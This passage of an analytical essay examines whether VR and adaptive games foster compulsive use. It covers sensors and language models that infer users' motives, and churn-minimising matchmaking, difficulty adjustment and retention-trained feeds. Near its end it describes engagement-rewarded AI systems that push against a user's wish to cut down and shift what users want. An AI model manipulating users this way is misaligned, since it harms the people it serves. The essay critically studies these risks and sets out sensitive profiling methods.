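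Some web pages, including Birches Health's *VR Addiction*, state that VR is 44% more addictive than other gaming. The figure comes from a study by the headset maker HTC and the Communication University of China. Rui Chen, who led the research, described it in Skarredghost's interview *VR is 44% more addictive than flat gaming (according to a study)*.

Only 20 people took part. The VR group played *Half-Life: Alyx* and the control group played *Half-Life 2* on a computer, both in single-player mode. The researchers followed them over time, collecting biometric data and survey answers. They reported that the VR group's "addiction tendency" was 44% higher. Chen did not explain in the interview how the researchers calculated this tendency, and the study doesn't appear to have been published in English.

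A 44% higher score on an unexplained measure does not mean that 44% more people become addicted. Chen also said the trends they observed had not affected anyone's physical or mental health, so the study wasn't measuring compulsive use. It was probably measuring something closer to what Chen described as VR creating a habit more quickly, which he suggested could help people learn or exercise.

The choice of games is another problem, because *Half-Life 2* came out in 2004 and *Alyx* in 2020. Chen replied that the same developer made both games, and that the two groups' scores started close together and then diverged, which novelty would not explain. That reasonably addresses novelty, but people might also come to prefer *Alyx* over several sessions because it is a better game. Chen reported p-values well below 1%, which would suggest that the difference between the groups was not just chance,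 but not that the headset caused it.

### Nausea, fatigue and abandoned headsets

Headsets impose physical limits that screens mostly don't. *Focusing on cybersickness* (Garrido, Frías-Hiciano and colleagues, 2022) reports that cybersickness, which resembles motion sickness, has hampered the adoption of VR. Long sessions can be unpleasant in other ways. *One week working in the metaverse led to 19% more anxiety* (Bove, 2022) describes a study in which a week of working in VR increased anxiety by 19% and reduced productivity by 16%. But office work is a poor guide to how long someone would play a game they love.

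Discomfort doesn't stop everyone. *Health and Behavioral Characteristics of Metaverse Users in Japan*, a 2025 survey of 417 people who mostly used VRChat, found that over half spent at least three hours per session and about 40% reported health problems. People who became seriously ill from headsets had probably quit before the survey, so discomfort may do more to keep people from becoming regular users than to limit those who already are. He and colleagues suggest that motion sickness could also help explain why older users had lower rates of addiction.

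Lighter devices would remove only some of these limits. They should reduce neck strain and head fatigue, both of which Homma and colleagues included in their questionnaire. They would do much less about cybersickness, which researchers commonly attribute to a conflict between the movement the eyes see and the stillness the inner ear senses. Better tracking and gentler ways of moving through a virtual world could reduce cybersickness. An adaptive system might also slow the movement when it detected that a user was starting to feel ill, which would make the user more comfortable but also remove a reason to take a break.

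People abandon headsets for other reasons too, such as boredom or a lack of friends who own one. Research on this is new. Cummings (2023) describes his study of headset owners as among the first to examine how their psychological traits affect adoption and everyday use.

If headsets became more comfortable, the number of compulsive users could rise even while the rate among regular users fell. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 buyers keep using their headsets, and that 4% of them develop a problem. A lighter device keeps another 300, who are less keen and have a rate of 1%:

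- before: 4% of 300 = 12 people
- after: 12 + 1% of 300 = 15 people, or 2.5% of the 600 regular users

A survey of regular users would report an improvement, although three more people had a problem.

### The missing studies

None of the surveys of VR users followed people over time. A better study would recruit people before they first used a headset and question them regularly for at least a year, which could show whether embodiment rises before or after they lose control. Susanne Baumgartner, in another chapter of *Virtual Worlds and Well-being*, argues that researchers may have underestimated the effects of digital media by missing first-time users, whose reactions could be strongest before they adapt.

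Researchers could separate the effect of a VR headset from the traits of people who buy one by randomly assigning people to play the same game at home, either in VR or on a screen. A second experiment could give everyone a headset, but show half of them a full virtual body and the rest only a pair of floating hands. Before each session, players would say when they planned to stop. The researchers would record how long they played past that time and ask how much they had enjoyed the extra play.

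A study would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compulsive use from 2% to 4% at the usual statistical threshold. A study of overruns would probably need far fewer people, because every player provides a measurement. Overruns would be a weaker guide to lasting harm, but a company with a popular VR game could start recording them now.

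## What sensors, behaviour and conversation reveal about a user's motives

An adaptive system has to guess why people are using it as well as when they are about to leave. In the earlier example, the system put a 70% chance on Dana wanting company. How well it could make such a guess depends on what it is trying to infer:

- A momentary state, such as arousal or attention, lasts for seconds or minutes. Dana is bored right now.
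- A stable preference lasts for months or years. Dana likes building games more than shooting games.
- A deeper motive is a need that can explain many preferences, such as a need for status, comfort or company. Dana plays because she is lonely.

Body and brain sensors are mainly useful for detecting momentary states, while records of what people choose are better for inferring preferences. Evidence on deeper motives is limited, and the best of it comes from language.

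| Source | Momentary state | Stable preference | Deeper motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye and body movement | What holds the user's gaze, or whether they are restless | Some clues over many sessions | No good evidence |
| Heart rate and skin signals | Arousal, but not its cause | Only if matched to events in the game | No good evidence |
| Scalp EEG | A rough guess at attention or engagement | Little | No good evidence |
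| Wrist muscle sensors | Hand movement and muscle tension | Little | No good evidence |
| Play records | Pauses, mistakes and attempts to leave | Good evidence from repeated choices | Plausible guesses |
| Conversation | What users say they feel | What they say they like, plus a rough idea of personality | What they say they need, plus clues in their wording |

### Sensors in current devices

All the main VR headsets track the head and hands, because games need this data to work. Other sensors are less common:

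- **Eyes:** Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest Pro track gaze. Meta's cheaper Quest 3 does not.
- **Face:** The Quest Pro has cameras that point at the user's face and record expressions.
- **Heart and skin:** Most smartwatches measure heart rate, and a few also measure sweat on the skin.
- **Wrist muscles:** Meta's Neural Band, which comes with a pair of its smart glasses, detects the electrical activity of muscles.
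- **Brain:** Some consumer headbands record EEG, but VR headsets with built-in EEG are mainly research equipment.

Headset makers have access to the raw data their devices record, while outside developers may get only part of it, according to *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on headset motion data (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026). On the Vision Pro, for example, an app receives the user's selections but not a record of everything they looked at. A company that makes both the headset and the game could therefore know more about its users than other developers do, where the law allows it to combine the data.

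### What movement reveals

Most research on headset motion is about identifying users rather than working out what they want. Ibragimov and colleagues found 62 studies on inferring information about users from their movements. Of these, 49 focused on recognising individuals, seven on inferring mental or emotional states, and only three on behaviour, intentions or preferences.

The best-known recognition study, *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used recordings of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. The researchers trained a model on five minutes of each person's head and hand motion, then tested it on separate sessions. The model identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of motion and 73.20% of the time from 10 seconds. A random guess would be right about once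 in 55,000 attempts.

Later work suggests that identifying people by their motion is much harder across different games. In *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) recorded 49 people in five VR applications and tested their model on 17 of them. Given ten minutes of motion, the model identified everyone correctly when it already had a recording of them in the same application. When that recording came from a different application, its average accuracy was 30.8%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The perfect score may overstate the model's accuracy, because each person used each application only once, so the model was comparing motion from a single sitting.

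*Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure from this study, 78.5% accuracy across applications, which can mislead because the test included earlier recordings from the same application. It also cites a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time. In the published version of their paper, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) call the current risk of unwanted identification limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models improve.

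Recognising a player by their motion adds little in a game that requires a login. It matters more if a company can use motion to connect someone's anonymous account to years of records under their name.

Movement also carries some information about what a person is like. For Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, 1,006 *Beat Saber* players answered questions about themselves and shared recordings of their play. The researchers turned the answers into 50 two-way classifications, such as higher or lower income, and trained a model on each. It did better than chance on 41 of them. Chance was 50%, and the results included:

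- height: 86.7%
- country: 81.7%
- age: 78.3%
- income: 68.8%
- substance use: 64.0%
- political orientation: 58.0%

These figures overstate how accurate the model would be for an average player. For characteristics measured on a scale, such as height, the researchers usually left out people in the middle, who are the hardest to classify. The researchers also note that the model may have inferred some characteristics indirectly. For instance, it could have predicted that someone had never married from signs that they were young.

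None of the 50 classifications was a motive. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that researchers can often reuse the same motion data and type of model for a new purpose by changing the labels they train it on. A company could therefore try to train a model to detect loneliness or a need for status. Reliable labels would be hard to find, because there is no way to measure why someone plays as directly as one can measure their height.

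### Heart rate, skin, eyes and muscles

Heart rate and sweat on the skin respond to both arousal and exercise. In the five-application study, people moved their left hand almost six times as far in *Beat Saber* as in a virtual conversation. A system that did not account for movement could mistake the effort of playing a fast song for emotion. Accuracy also depends on how strong the emotion is and how researchers decide what someone felt, so no single accuracy figure for these signals would apply to every game.

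Eye tracking is more specific because it shows what the user is looking at. If Dana's pulse rises every time she looks at one character, the system has reason to think he matters to her, but it can't tell whether she finds him attractive, annoying or frightening. Pupils also widen with arousal, but they respond strongly to brightness, so the system would have to allow for changes in the scene's lighting.

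A wrist muscle sensor can detect small finger movements, which makes it useful for controlling a device. It might also pick up hesitation or a tense grip, but there doesn't appear to be good evidence that it can reveal preferences or motives.

### The EEG engagement index

EEG records a mixture of electrical rhythms, which software separates by frequency. A commonly used "engagement index" compares the strength, or power, of three of them:

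engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Theta brain waves have frequencies of 4–8 cycles per second, alpha waves 8–13 and beta waves 13–30. Beta waves tend to be stronger when people concentrate, and alpha and theta waves when they are relaxed or drowsy.

Suppose that a player has a beta power of 9 and alpha and theta powers of 6 each. Her index is 9 / (6 + 6) = 0.75. Two quite different events could raise it to 1:

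- She concentrates harder and her alpha falls to 3, so the index is 9 / (3 + 6) = 1.
- She clenches her jaw and the muscle activity adds 3 to the beta reading, so the index is 12 / (6 + 6) = 1.

This is a serious problem in a headset, where people constantly move their heads. *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) tested the index in a headset with eight EEG electrodes. Twenty-two sighted people looked at a virtual desk through a simulation of a bionic eye, which turned the scene into a coarse pattern of light spots. They had to find a named object and centre it in their view.

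Participants did 20 trials without feedback, 90 training trials and then another 20 without feedback. After each training trial, a coloured screen showed a rating of their engagement on a five-level scale from "Drifting" to "Crystal Clear". For 12 people, the rating was based on how their index compared with their own average from the first 20 trials. The other ten saw the same screen, but with random ratings (sham feedback).

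| | Real feedback | Sham feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before training | 17.84° | 15.15° |
| Average error after training | 10.66° | 8.29° |
| Improvement | 7.18° | 6.86° |
| Average index during training | 0.70 | 0.79 |

People given random ratings improved by almost as much as the seven degrees seen with real EEG feedback, so practice is the most likely explanation. Without this sham group, the improvement would have looked like a success for the feedback. Real feedback also didn't reliably raise the index.

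However, this is weak evidence that the feedback had no effect. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 7.5 degrees less improvement than sham feedback to 8 degrees more. That range includes a benefit as large as the whole practice effect. It is also unclear from the study why the feedback didn't help, if indeed it didn't. The index may be a poor measure of engagement, one session may be too short to learn to control it, or the ratings may have come too late to be useful.

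The researchers showed people their scores but left the task unchanged, so the study didn't test an adaptive game. A game that used the index to adjust its difficulty wouldn't need players to control their brain activity, as long as the index tracked something useful. The evidence that it does is mixed. People with a higher index made smaller errors in the real-feedback group (a correlation of −0.66), but the correlation was weak in the sham group (−0.13). If the index were a good measure of engagement, it should probably have predicted errors in both groups. With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

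Even a perfect engagement index would show only how engaged someone was, not why. Research on EEG in education has a similar focus. *Bibliometric-enhanced Systematic Literature Review of EEG in Education* (Wijaya, Hasibuan and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, in which engagement, attention and learning style were prominent topics. It also reports that researchers still struggle to connect brain signals with students' visible behaviour.

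### Inferring personality from what people say

Researchers have tested personality traits more thoroughly than motives, though the two are different. Most studies use the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compare a language model's scores with people's questionnaire answers, usually by calculating a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

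In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people had 20 short chats with a language model, answering questions such as whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after a long day. A second model scored each person's personality from the chats. The correlations between these scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

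If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.58 would put about 70% of people in the correct half of the population for that trait, and a correlation of 0.38 about 62%. Random guessing would put 50% in the correct half. The study is also small enough that the true correlation for agreeableness could be close to zero.

Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as statistically equivalent for three traits, which overstates their result. They found no significant difference between the average scores, but the averages could match even if the model gave most individuals the wrong score.

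A larger study, which analysed 518 people, had much worse results. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave four language models transcripts of interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences and found no correlation above 0.27. One of the models was inaccurate even though its scores were usually very similar when it was given the same interviews again.

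The study's method probably made the models look worse than they were. The researchers removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts before giving them to the models. The standard word list they used includes "I", "am" and "not", so "I am not lazy" would become "lazy". They also measured personality with only ten questions, which made the comparison noisy.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report stronger results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Seven commercial language models, without special training for the task, scored people's personalities from video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The scores matched people's own ratings about as well as or better than established methods do, and the average across the models matched best. The scores also helped predict people's daily behaviour and mental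 health.

The University of Michigan's announcement of these results, *Say what's on your mind*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do, but later says that the study of just over 160 people did not test this.

These studies used general-purpose models, and a company with plenty of data could probably do better. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models without task-specific training did worst at scoring written answers, and that customised models came closer to people's own ratings. Longer conversations may also help. Matšenas and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to reproduce many of those people's answers to other questions.

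A language model can probably form a rough picture of someone's personality from an ordinary conversation. That could be useful across millions of users, even though it would often be wrong about individual users.

### Inferring needs from stories

Psychologists have long used storytelling to try to detect "implicit" motives, which people may not be aware of. They show people ambiguous pictures, ask them to write a story about each one, and score the stories for signs of particular needs. A story about two friends making up after a quarrel would suggest a need for affiliation, meaning friendly relationships. Other stories might suggest a need for achievement or for power over others.

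Scoring the stories used to take experts a long time. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes language models trained on 85,028 sentences to do this work. On stories outside the training data, the models' scores agreed closely with those of human coders, at 0.85 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Where the models and the original coders strongly disagreed about a sentence, three new coders agreed with the models 85% of the time.

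This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI can detect deeper motives, but it shows that the models can apply the coding rules, not that the rules reveal what drives a person. *Social Media Unrest Prediction during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) notes that researchers dispute the reliability of implicit motive tests, partly because the results generally don't match the motives people report. Supporters can reply that we should expect a test of unconscious needs to disagree with a questionnaire. If so, it is hard to know what would count as the right answer for a particular person.

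It's also unclear how well the models work outside picture stories. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) applied them to people's everyday posts in a study of mental health, but this use doesn't show that the scores are accurate. *Motivational Computing* (2026) reports that another motive-coding model had trouble with idioms, metaphors and less explicit language, all of which are common in game conversation. For example, a model could easily misread "I'm dead, carry me", which is a request for a teammate's help.

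### Are brain signals the main route to deeper motives?

Ordinary behaviour and conversation probably reveal more about what a user really wants than scalp EEG does, because they can help to separate one motive from another.

To see why, return to Dana. Suppose that players who want company agree to help a character 80% of the time, while players who want a challenge do so 40% of the time. The system starts with a 70% estimate that she wants company, and she agrees to help:

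- she wants company and agrees: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- she wants a challenge and agrees: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- new estimate that she wants company: 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12) = 82%

After five such choices, the estimate would be almost 99% if each one were independent evidence. In practice the choices would be partly redundant, because Dana might always help out of politeness, and a system that ignored this would be overconfident. But a play record can contain thousands of choices of many kinds.

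Now suppose the system has only her EEG engagement index, and it is high. If people absorbed in a conversation and people absorbed in a puzzle are equally likely to have a high index, the reading provides no evidence about her motive, and the estimate stays at 70%.

In conversation, the system can also ask about a user's motives. Dana might say that she is lonely, and a character could follow up with a question about her friends. People lie about their motives and misunderstand them, so her answer wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be more informative than a rise in beta power.

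Brain signals could plausibly matter more in future. They might reveal a reaction that someone hides or doesn't notice, and they could add to the evidence a system already has from behaviour. A response to a single event, such as losing a place in the rankings, would also be more informative than an average over several minutes. Implanted electrodes can record much more detailed signals than EEG, but few people have them, and those who do have them for medical reasons.

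Researchers could help settle this by collecting play records, conversations and EEG from the same players, then using each source to predict a choice that separates two motives, such as whether to join friends or enter a ranked contest alone. The most useful result would be how much EEG improved predictions based on the other two sources. No such study appears to exist, and the language studies described above used chats, interviews, diaries and stories, not speech recorded during an immersive game.

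Escape, which Griffiths linked to addiction, may be one of the most important motives to detect for compulsive use. The story-coding models have no category for it. But Dana had already told a character about her bad day at work, which a game could pick up through a microphone, and it could use her login to check whether she tends to play longer after days like that.

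## How games and feeds adapt to keep people engaged

Games and video feeds on ordinary screens already use records of wins, losses, clicks and return visits to choose an opponent, a puzzle or the next video. Published live tests show that this can increase use. The largest effect described below was an increase of about 20% in play among the less active players of a puzzle game. But these tests measured only how much people used the products, not whether anyone had lost control of their use.

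### Matchmaking that minimises churn

Online games usually match players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a close contest. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) questioned that assumption. The paper, written by a team that included researchers at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA), proposed choosing opponents to minimise churn, which occurs when a player stops playing for a set period.

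They began with data from a popular EA game. The share of players who stopped for at least a week depended on their last three results:

| Last three results | Stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

The proposed system uses such patterns in three steps:

1. It estimates from skill ratings how likely each player is to beat each possible opponent.
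2. It predicts both players' churn risks after each possible result, weights them by how likely the result is, and adds them up.
3. It chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total risk.

In symbols, let c(i, j) be the risk that player i churns after facing player j. The system chooses the pairing M that minimises:

Σ [c(i, j) + c(j, i)], summed over every pair (i, j) in M

Suppose that player A has lost twice in a row and player B has won twice. Ignoring draws, and taking 2.65% as the risk after two losses and a win, the totals are:

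- if A wins: 2.65% + 4.9% = 7.55%
- if B wins: 5.1% + 3.7% = 8.8%

The system can't control the result, but it therefore favours pairing A with a weaker B, whom A is likely to beat. If A has a 70% chance of winning, the expected total is 0.7 × 7.55% + 0.3 × 8.8%, or about 7.93%, compared with 8.18% for an even match. The difference is one fewer lost player in about 400 such matches.

One player has to lose, and losing instead of winning raises player A's risk by 2.45 percentage points but player B's by only 1.2. The system therefore steers the loss towards B, possibly without either player noticing.

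Chen and colleagues also worked out that fair matching would be the best policy if churn depended only on the next result, evenly matched players drew more often, and draws kept people playing. If draws drove people away instead, it would be the worst. But about 20% of matches in their data were draws whatever the skill gap, so this argument doesn't apply to the game they studied. Any advantage there has to come from players' earlier results, as it does with A and B.

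To test the idea, they built a simulation from 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people. It used a much shorter definition of churn, which was not playing again within eight hours. In a pool of 400 players, an average of 209.4 continued after a round under the new system and 207.4 under skill matching. The gain was between 0.3% and 0.9% in pools of 200 to 500 players. In a pool of 100, the new system did worse than skill matching. (The paper gives the top of the range as 1.1%, but its percentages match a comparison with random pairing.)

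The paper also says that the system would retain 15% more players after 20 rounds, a figure that comes from compounding an average gain of 0.7% per round (1.007 to the power of 20). This extrapolation isn't very meaningful, because only about 52% of the simulated players continued after each round. At that rate, about two players in a million would remain after 20 rounds, and 15% more would still be very few. Real players in the middle of a long session are probably less likely to stop, but the simulation didn't follow players through long sessions.

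This was a simulation, and the paper gives no evidence that EA used the system in a live game. According to the paper, a company could replace churn with another objective, such as playing time or spending. The rest of the method would stay much the same.

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, calculated larger gains when matches are planned many rounds ahead instead of one. Their simplest model, which shows why this could help, assumes that players quit after two losses in a row. It has two skill levels, with even odds between equals and a certain win for a stronger player against a weaker one. Under skill matching, a player who has just won will last five more rounds on average, and one who has just lost will last three. The system can do better by matching a strong player who has just lost with a weaker one who has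 just won, because the strong player is sure to win and the weaker one can lose once without quitting.

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei fitted a more realistic model to 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess. According to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release for the journal version, the best policy increased engagement by 4% to 6% compared with skill matching. Lichess did not test the policy on its players. The researchers also proved that the total benefit in their model is finite, so it cannot keep growing exponentially.

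### Live tests of matchmaking

The live tests mostly suggest that fair matches keep players engaged. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) describes an experiment in North America in which the company allowed wider skill gaps in some players' matches. Those players quit more matches in progress and were less likely to return to the game. 80 Level's *Activision's Call of Duty Experiment Shows How Skill Difference Makes Players Quit* reports that only the top 10% by skill were happy to come back, and that the effect was largest for the bottom 30%, at 1.75%. GamesBeat's report that 90% of players returned less refers to the share of players in the affected skill groups, not the size of the fall.

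The simulations could still be right, because Activision loosened matching for everyone in the test group, whereas the EA proposal would give an easy match only to someone who seemed likely to leave. Random pairing also did worse than skill matching in the Lichess calculations.

Fairness and engagement can also improve together. *CUPID* (2024) describes a system that rearranged players into more balanced teams in an online battle game. In a live test, the system improved several measures of engagement, including how often players cancelled their search for a match. *CHAMP* (2026) describes a successor that reduced one-sided matches in a 30-day test on tens of millions of players. The test mainly measured gaps in gold and kills between teams, so it is evidence about fairness more than retention.

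The Chinese company NetEase has gone further in making engagement a goal. In *EnMatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a system that predicts how engaging a match will be and uses the prediction to choose teams. The system is also meant to keep matches fair. They tested it online in two games.

None of these systems needs much information about a player's motives. *Level Up*, an earlier proposal, models players in a little more depth by estimating a hidden "engagement state" from their participation over time and choosing matches to suit it. That state predicts how much someone will play, but not whether they are playing for company or to escape a bad day.

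### Dynamic difficulty adjustment

A single-player game can change how hard the next level is, which designers call dynamic difficulty adjustment. Older versions made the game harder or easier by a fixed amount when the player showed signs of boredom or frustration.

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue et al., 2017) treats difficulty adjustment as an optimisation problem. It represents a player's progress as a network of states, with a probability of moving from each state to the next. The system adjusts the difficulty to change those probabilities and keep the player in the network as long as possible.

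A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that 10% of players quit after failing a round and 4% quit after winning one:

- with a 40% chance of winning, 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 10% = 7.6% quit per round, so players last about 13 rounds on average
- with a 60% chance of winning, 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4% quit per round, so players last about 16 rounds

Very easy levels might eventually bore people, so the lowest difficulty isn't always the best for keeping them engaged. EA used difficulty adjustment in several games and saw engagement rise by at most 9%, with a neutral effect on revenue from players.

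The most detailed live test is an experiment on 330,000 players of a free mobile puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*, analysed in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025). All the players had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave.

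The company randomly assigned some players to easier puzzles. Each midnight, its system counted how many rounds each of them had completed in the last seven days. If the total was below 20, the system made pieces of the same colour more likely to appear together. The increase was 20% for players just under the limit and 100% for those who had played five rounds or fewer. Once a player reached 20 rounds in a week, the difficulty went back to normal.

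The results for the first day and the two weeks after it were:

| | Normal difficulty | Easier puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won on the first day | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played on the first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Over 30 days, the group with easier puzzles averaged one more day of play and ten more completed rounds, which Ascarza and colleagues describe as an increase in engagement of about 20%.

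Players with easier boards also spent more, even though they bought less help per round. The company's designers had expected hard puzzles to make more money because stuck players buy extra help. But every 20 levels, starting at level 40, the game makes people wait five days or pay about $1 to continue, and players who had been making good progress were more willing to pay. They also played more rounds, which gave them more chances to buy something.

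This is strong evidence that adapting a game can cause people to play and spend more. The game adapted using only a simple rule based on one number, with no model of the player's personality or brain. However, the players were far from compulsive use. Rounds averaged about two minutes, so the company was targeting people who played for less than about 40 minutes a week, and the extra ten rounds added about 20 minutes of play in a month.

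### Feeds trained to bring people back

A recommender system chooses what to show each user, such as the next few videos in a feed. Many of these systems predict an immediate response, for example whether someone will watch a video to the end. Training one to increase return visits is harder, because a return may happen hours later and it is unclear which video led to it.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built for Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. It uses reinforcement learning to increase user retention, which means it learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. Existing models first predict eight kinds of user response to each video, including watching, liking and commenting. The new system then sets a weight for each prediction, adds up the weighted scores and shows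 the six videos with the highest totals.

For example, suppose video 1 scores 0.9 for watching and 0.1 for commenting, while video 2 scores 0.5 and 0.6. If watching has a weight of 1 and commenting 0.5, video 1 ranks higher, with 0.95 to video 2's 0.8. If the system raises the weight on commenting to 2, video 2 ranks higher, with 1.7 to 1.1. By adjusting weights this way, the system can learn, without being told, that a certain kind of user comes back sooner after seeing videos that provoke comments.

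Its main objective is to minimise the time between visits:

T₁ + 0.95 × T₂ + 0.95² × T₃ + …

Here T₁ is the gap before the user's next visit, T₂ the gap after that, and so on. The system also gets some reward for watch time and interactions such as likes.

Kuaishou compared this with its older method by randomly splitting users into two groups. After about 100 days, users with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often. The number of daily users was also 0.2% higher, and next-day retention 0.053% higher. These effects are tiny for an individual, but on an app with 300 million daily users, an extra 0.2% would be 600,000 people. Most of the gain appeared after day 80, so a month-long test would have missed it. Kuaishou has since fully launched the system.

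Cai and colleagues say that retention "reflects user satisfaction", but they report no separate measure of satisfaction. The time between visits is an especially poor measure of satisfaction at night. Someone who wakes at three and opens the app has a shorter gap than someone who sleeps until seven, so the system would score the worse night as the better result.

It also trains separate policies for very active and less active users, because their habits differ so much, but it trains both to shorten the time between visits. The puzzle game stopped helping players once they reached 20 rounds a week, but this system has no comparable cutoff for heavy users.

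Other kinds of platform are testing similar methods. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a late 2025 experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching site, in which the recommender boosted users it rated as likely to leave. Few people are likely to use a job site compulsively, but the method would work the same way on a social app.

### Language models and AI-made games

The systems described so far choose from opponents, boards or videos that already exist. A language model has many more options because it can write something new for the user. It can even write a whole game, and companies have begun to judge models by how long people play the games they write.

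In October 2026, the games company Playgama launched an index that ranks AI models and coding agents by the games they make. Feld (2026), in *Playgama launches AI Game Index to rank coding agents*, reports that the index uses playtime, players' likes and the models' share of new games. The likes are a useful addition to playtime because they give some sign of whether people enjoyed playing.

The index compares different games and doesn't change a game while someone is playing, so it isn't real-time adaptation. It could still produce a slower version of the loop if developers prefer the models at the top of the index and AI companies train their models to climb it. Later models would then get better at making games that hold people's attention. There is no sign yet that AI companies are training models this way, and good games might get as much playtime as compulsive ones.

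Language models can also adapt through conversation, as some relationship-seeking chatbots do.

### Patents, denials and rumours

Players often suspect that a game is secretly manipulating them, but the evidence for this varies a lot. EA holds a patent on changing a game's difficulty to keep people playing, which Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* dates to May 2019. The patent shows only that EA wanted to protect the idea, because companies patent many things they never use.

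In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA states that the patented technology was never in its FIFA, Madden or NHL games and never will be, and that it would not use such technology to give anyone an advantage in online multiplayer modes. Some players had sued EA, claiming that it did use the technology, but dropped the case after EA gave them technical information and let them speak to its engineers. This is EA's own account, though the plaintiffs' decision to drop the case makes it more believable. It is also consistent with the 9% result, because the 2017 paper says only that EA used the technique in "multiple games" and uses level-based games as its example.

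Some rumours about matchmaking are based on little evidence. People can easily take a published paper as proof that a particular game uses the method it describes. In *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?*, linxiagong (2025) describes receiving complaints from players after people linked the author's old research to *Marvel Rivals*, although the author had not studied that game and did not know its developers.

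Companies sometimes explain part of how their systems work. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes it official* reports that the game *Arc Raiders* matches players partly by an aggression rating, based on the fights they choose to start. This suggests some companies already match players by how they like to play as well as by skill.

When a company tests changes to a game, a well-designed test is hard for players to notice. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for companies, recommends "subtle, incremental changes" and suggests trying more noticeable ones in a small market first. This advice makes sense for avoiding disruption, but it also means that players usually can't tell whether a losing streak came from bad luck, better opponents or an experiment.

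### More use or more compulsive use

The live tests show that adaptation can increase use, but not that it increases compulsive use, because they measured rounds, returns, cancelled searches and spending. The puzzle game data, for instance, included how long each round lasted and what the player bought, but nothing about sleep, distress or failed attempts to stop.

The averages don't answer the question either, because they could hide a badly affected minority, as in the research on playing time and well-being. An average increase of ten rounds a month could mean that everyone played ten more, or that 2% of players completed 500 more each, about 17 extra hours, while the rest didn't change. A company could check this quickly by comparing the heaviest players in the two groups, and a short questionnaire would help separate enthusiasts from people who were struggling.

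The puzzle experiment had 330,000 players, far more than the about 1,140 per group needed to compare a 2% rate of problems with a 4% rate, as calculated earlier. Even if only 1% had answered a questionnaire, both groups would have been large enough, although people who answer may differ from those who don't. The rate of problems among such light players might also be well below 2%, which would require a larger sample.

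I suspect most of the extra use in these tests was not compulsive, mainly because the effects on individuals were so small. I'm less sure how far this applies to an immersive system. The tested systems changed one thing at a time, such as the opponent or the order of videos. An AI that controlled a whole virtual world could combine many such changes and make them within seconds instead of waiting until midnight. That might have a much larger effect, or the changes might overlap and add little.

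Even the puzzle game's modest rule could harm people who are trying to quit. Suppose someone who used to play 200 rounds a week decided that was too much and has cut down to three. The system would give this person the easiest boards available, because its data would show only a low count and wouldn't distinguish them from someone who had lost interest. A rule meant to reduce churn would then make it harder for this person to quit, just as they were beginning to succeed.

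## Why a system rewarded for engagement can change what users want

Like the puzzle game's rule, a system rewarded for engagement tries to reverse a drop in use, even when the user wants to cut down. People sometimes use a product more than they want to, so their use is a poor sign of what they value. A system that plans over many sessions can also raise its score by changing what its users want, which is called a preference shift.

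Both problems can arise even if the company isn't greedy. The theory behind them is fairly solid, but the evidence comes from mathematical models, simulated users, recommender systems and text chatbots, not from immersive systems.

### Using something against one's own wishes

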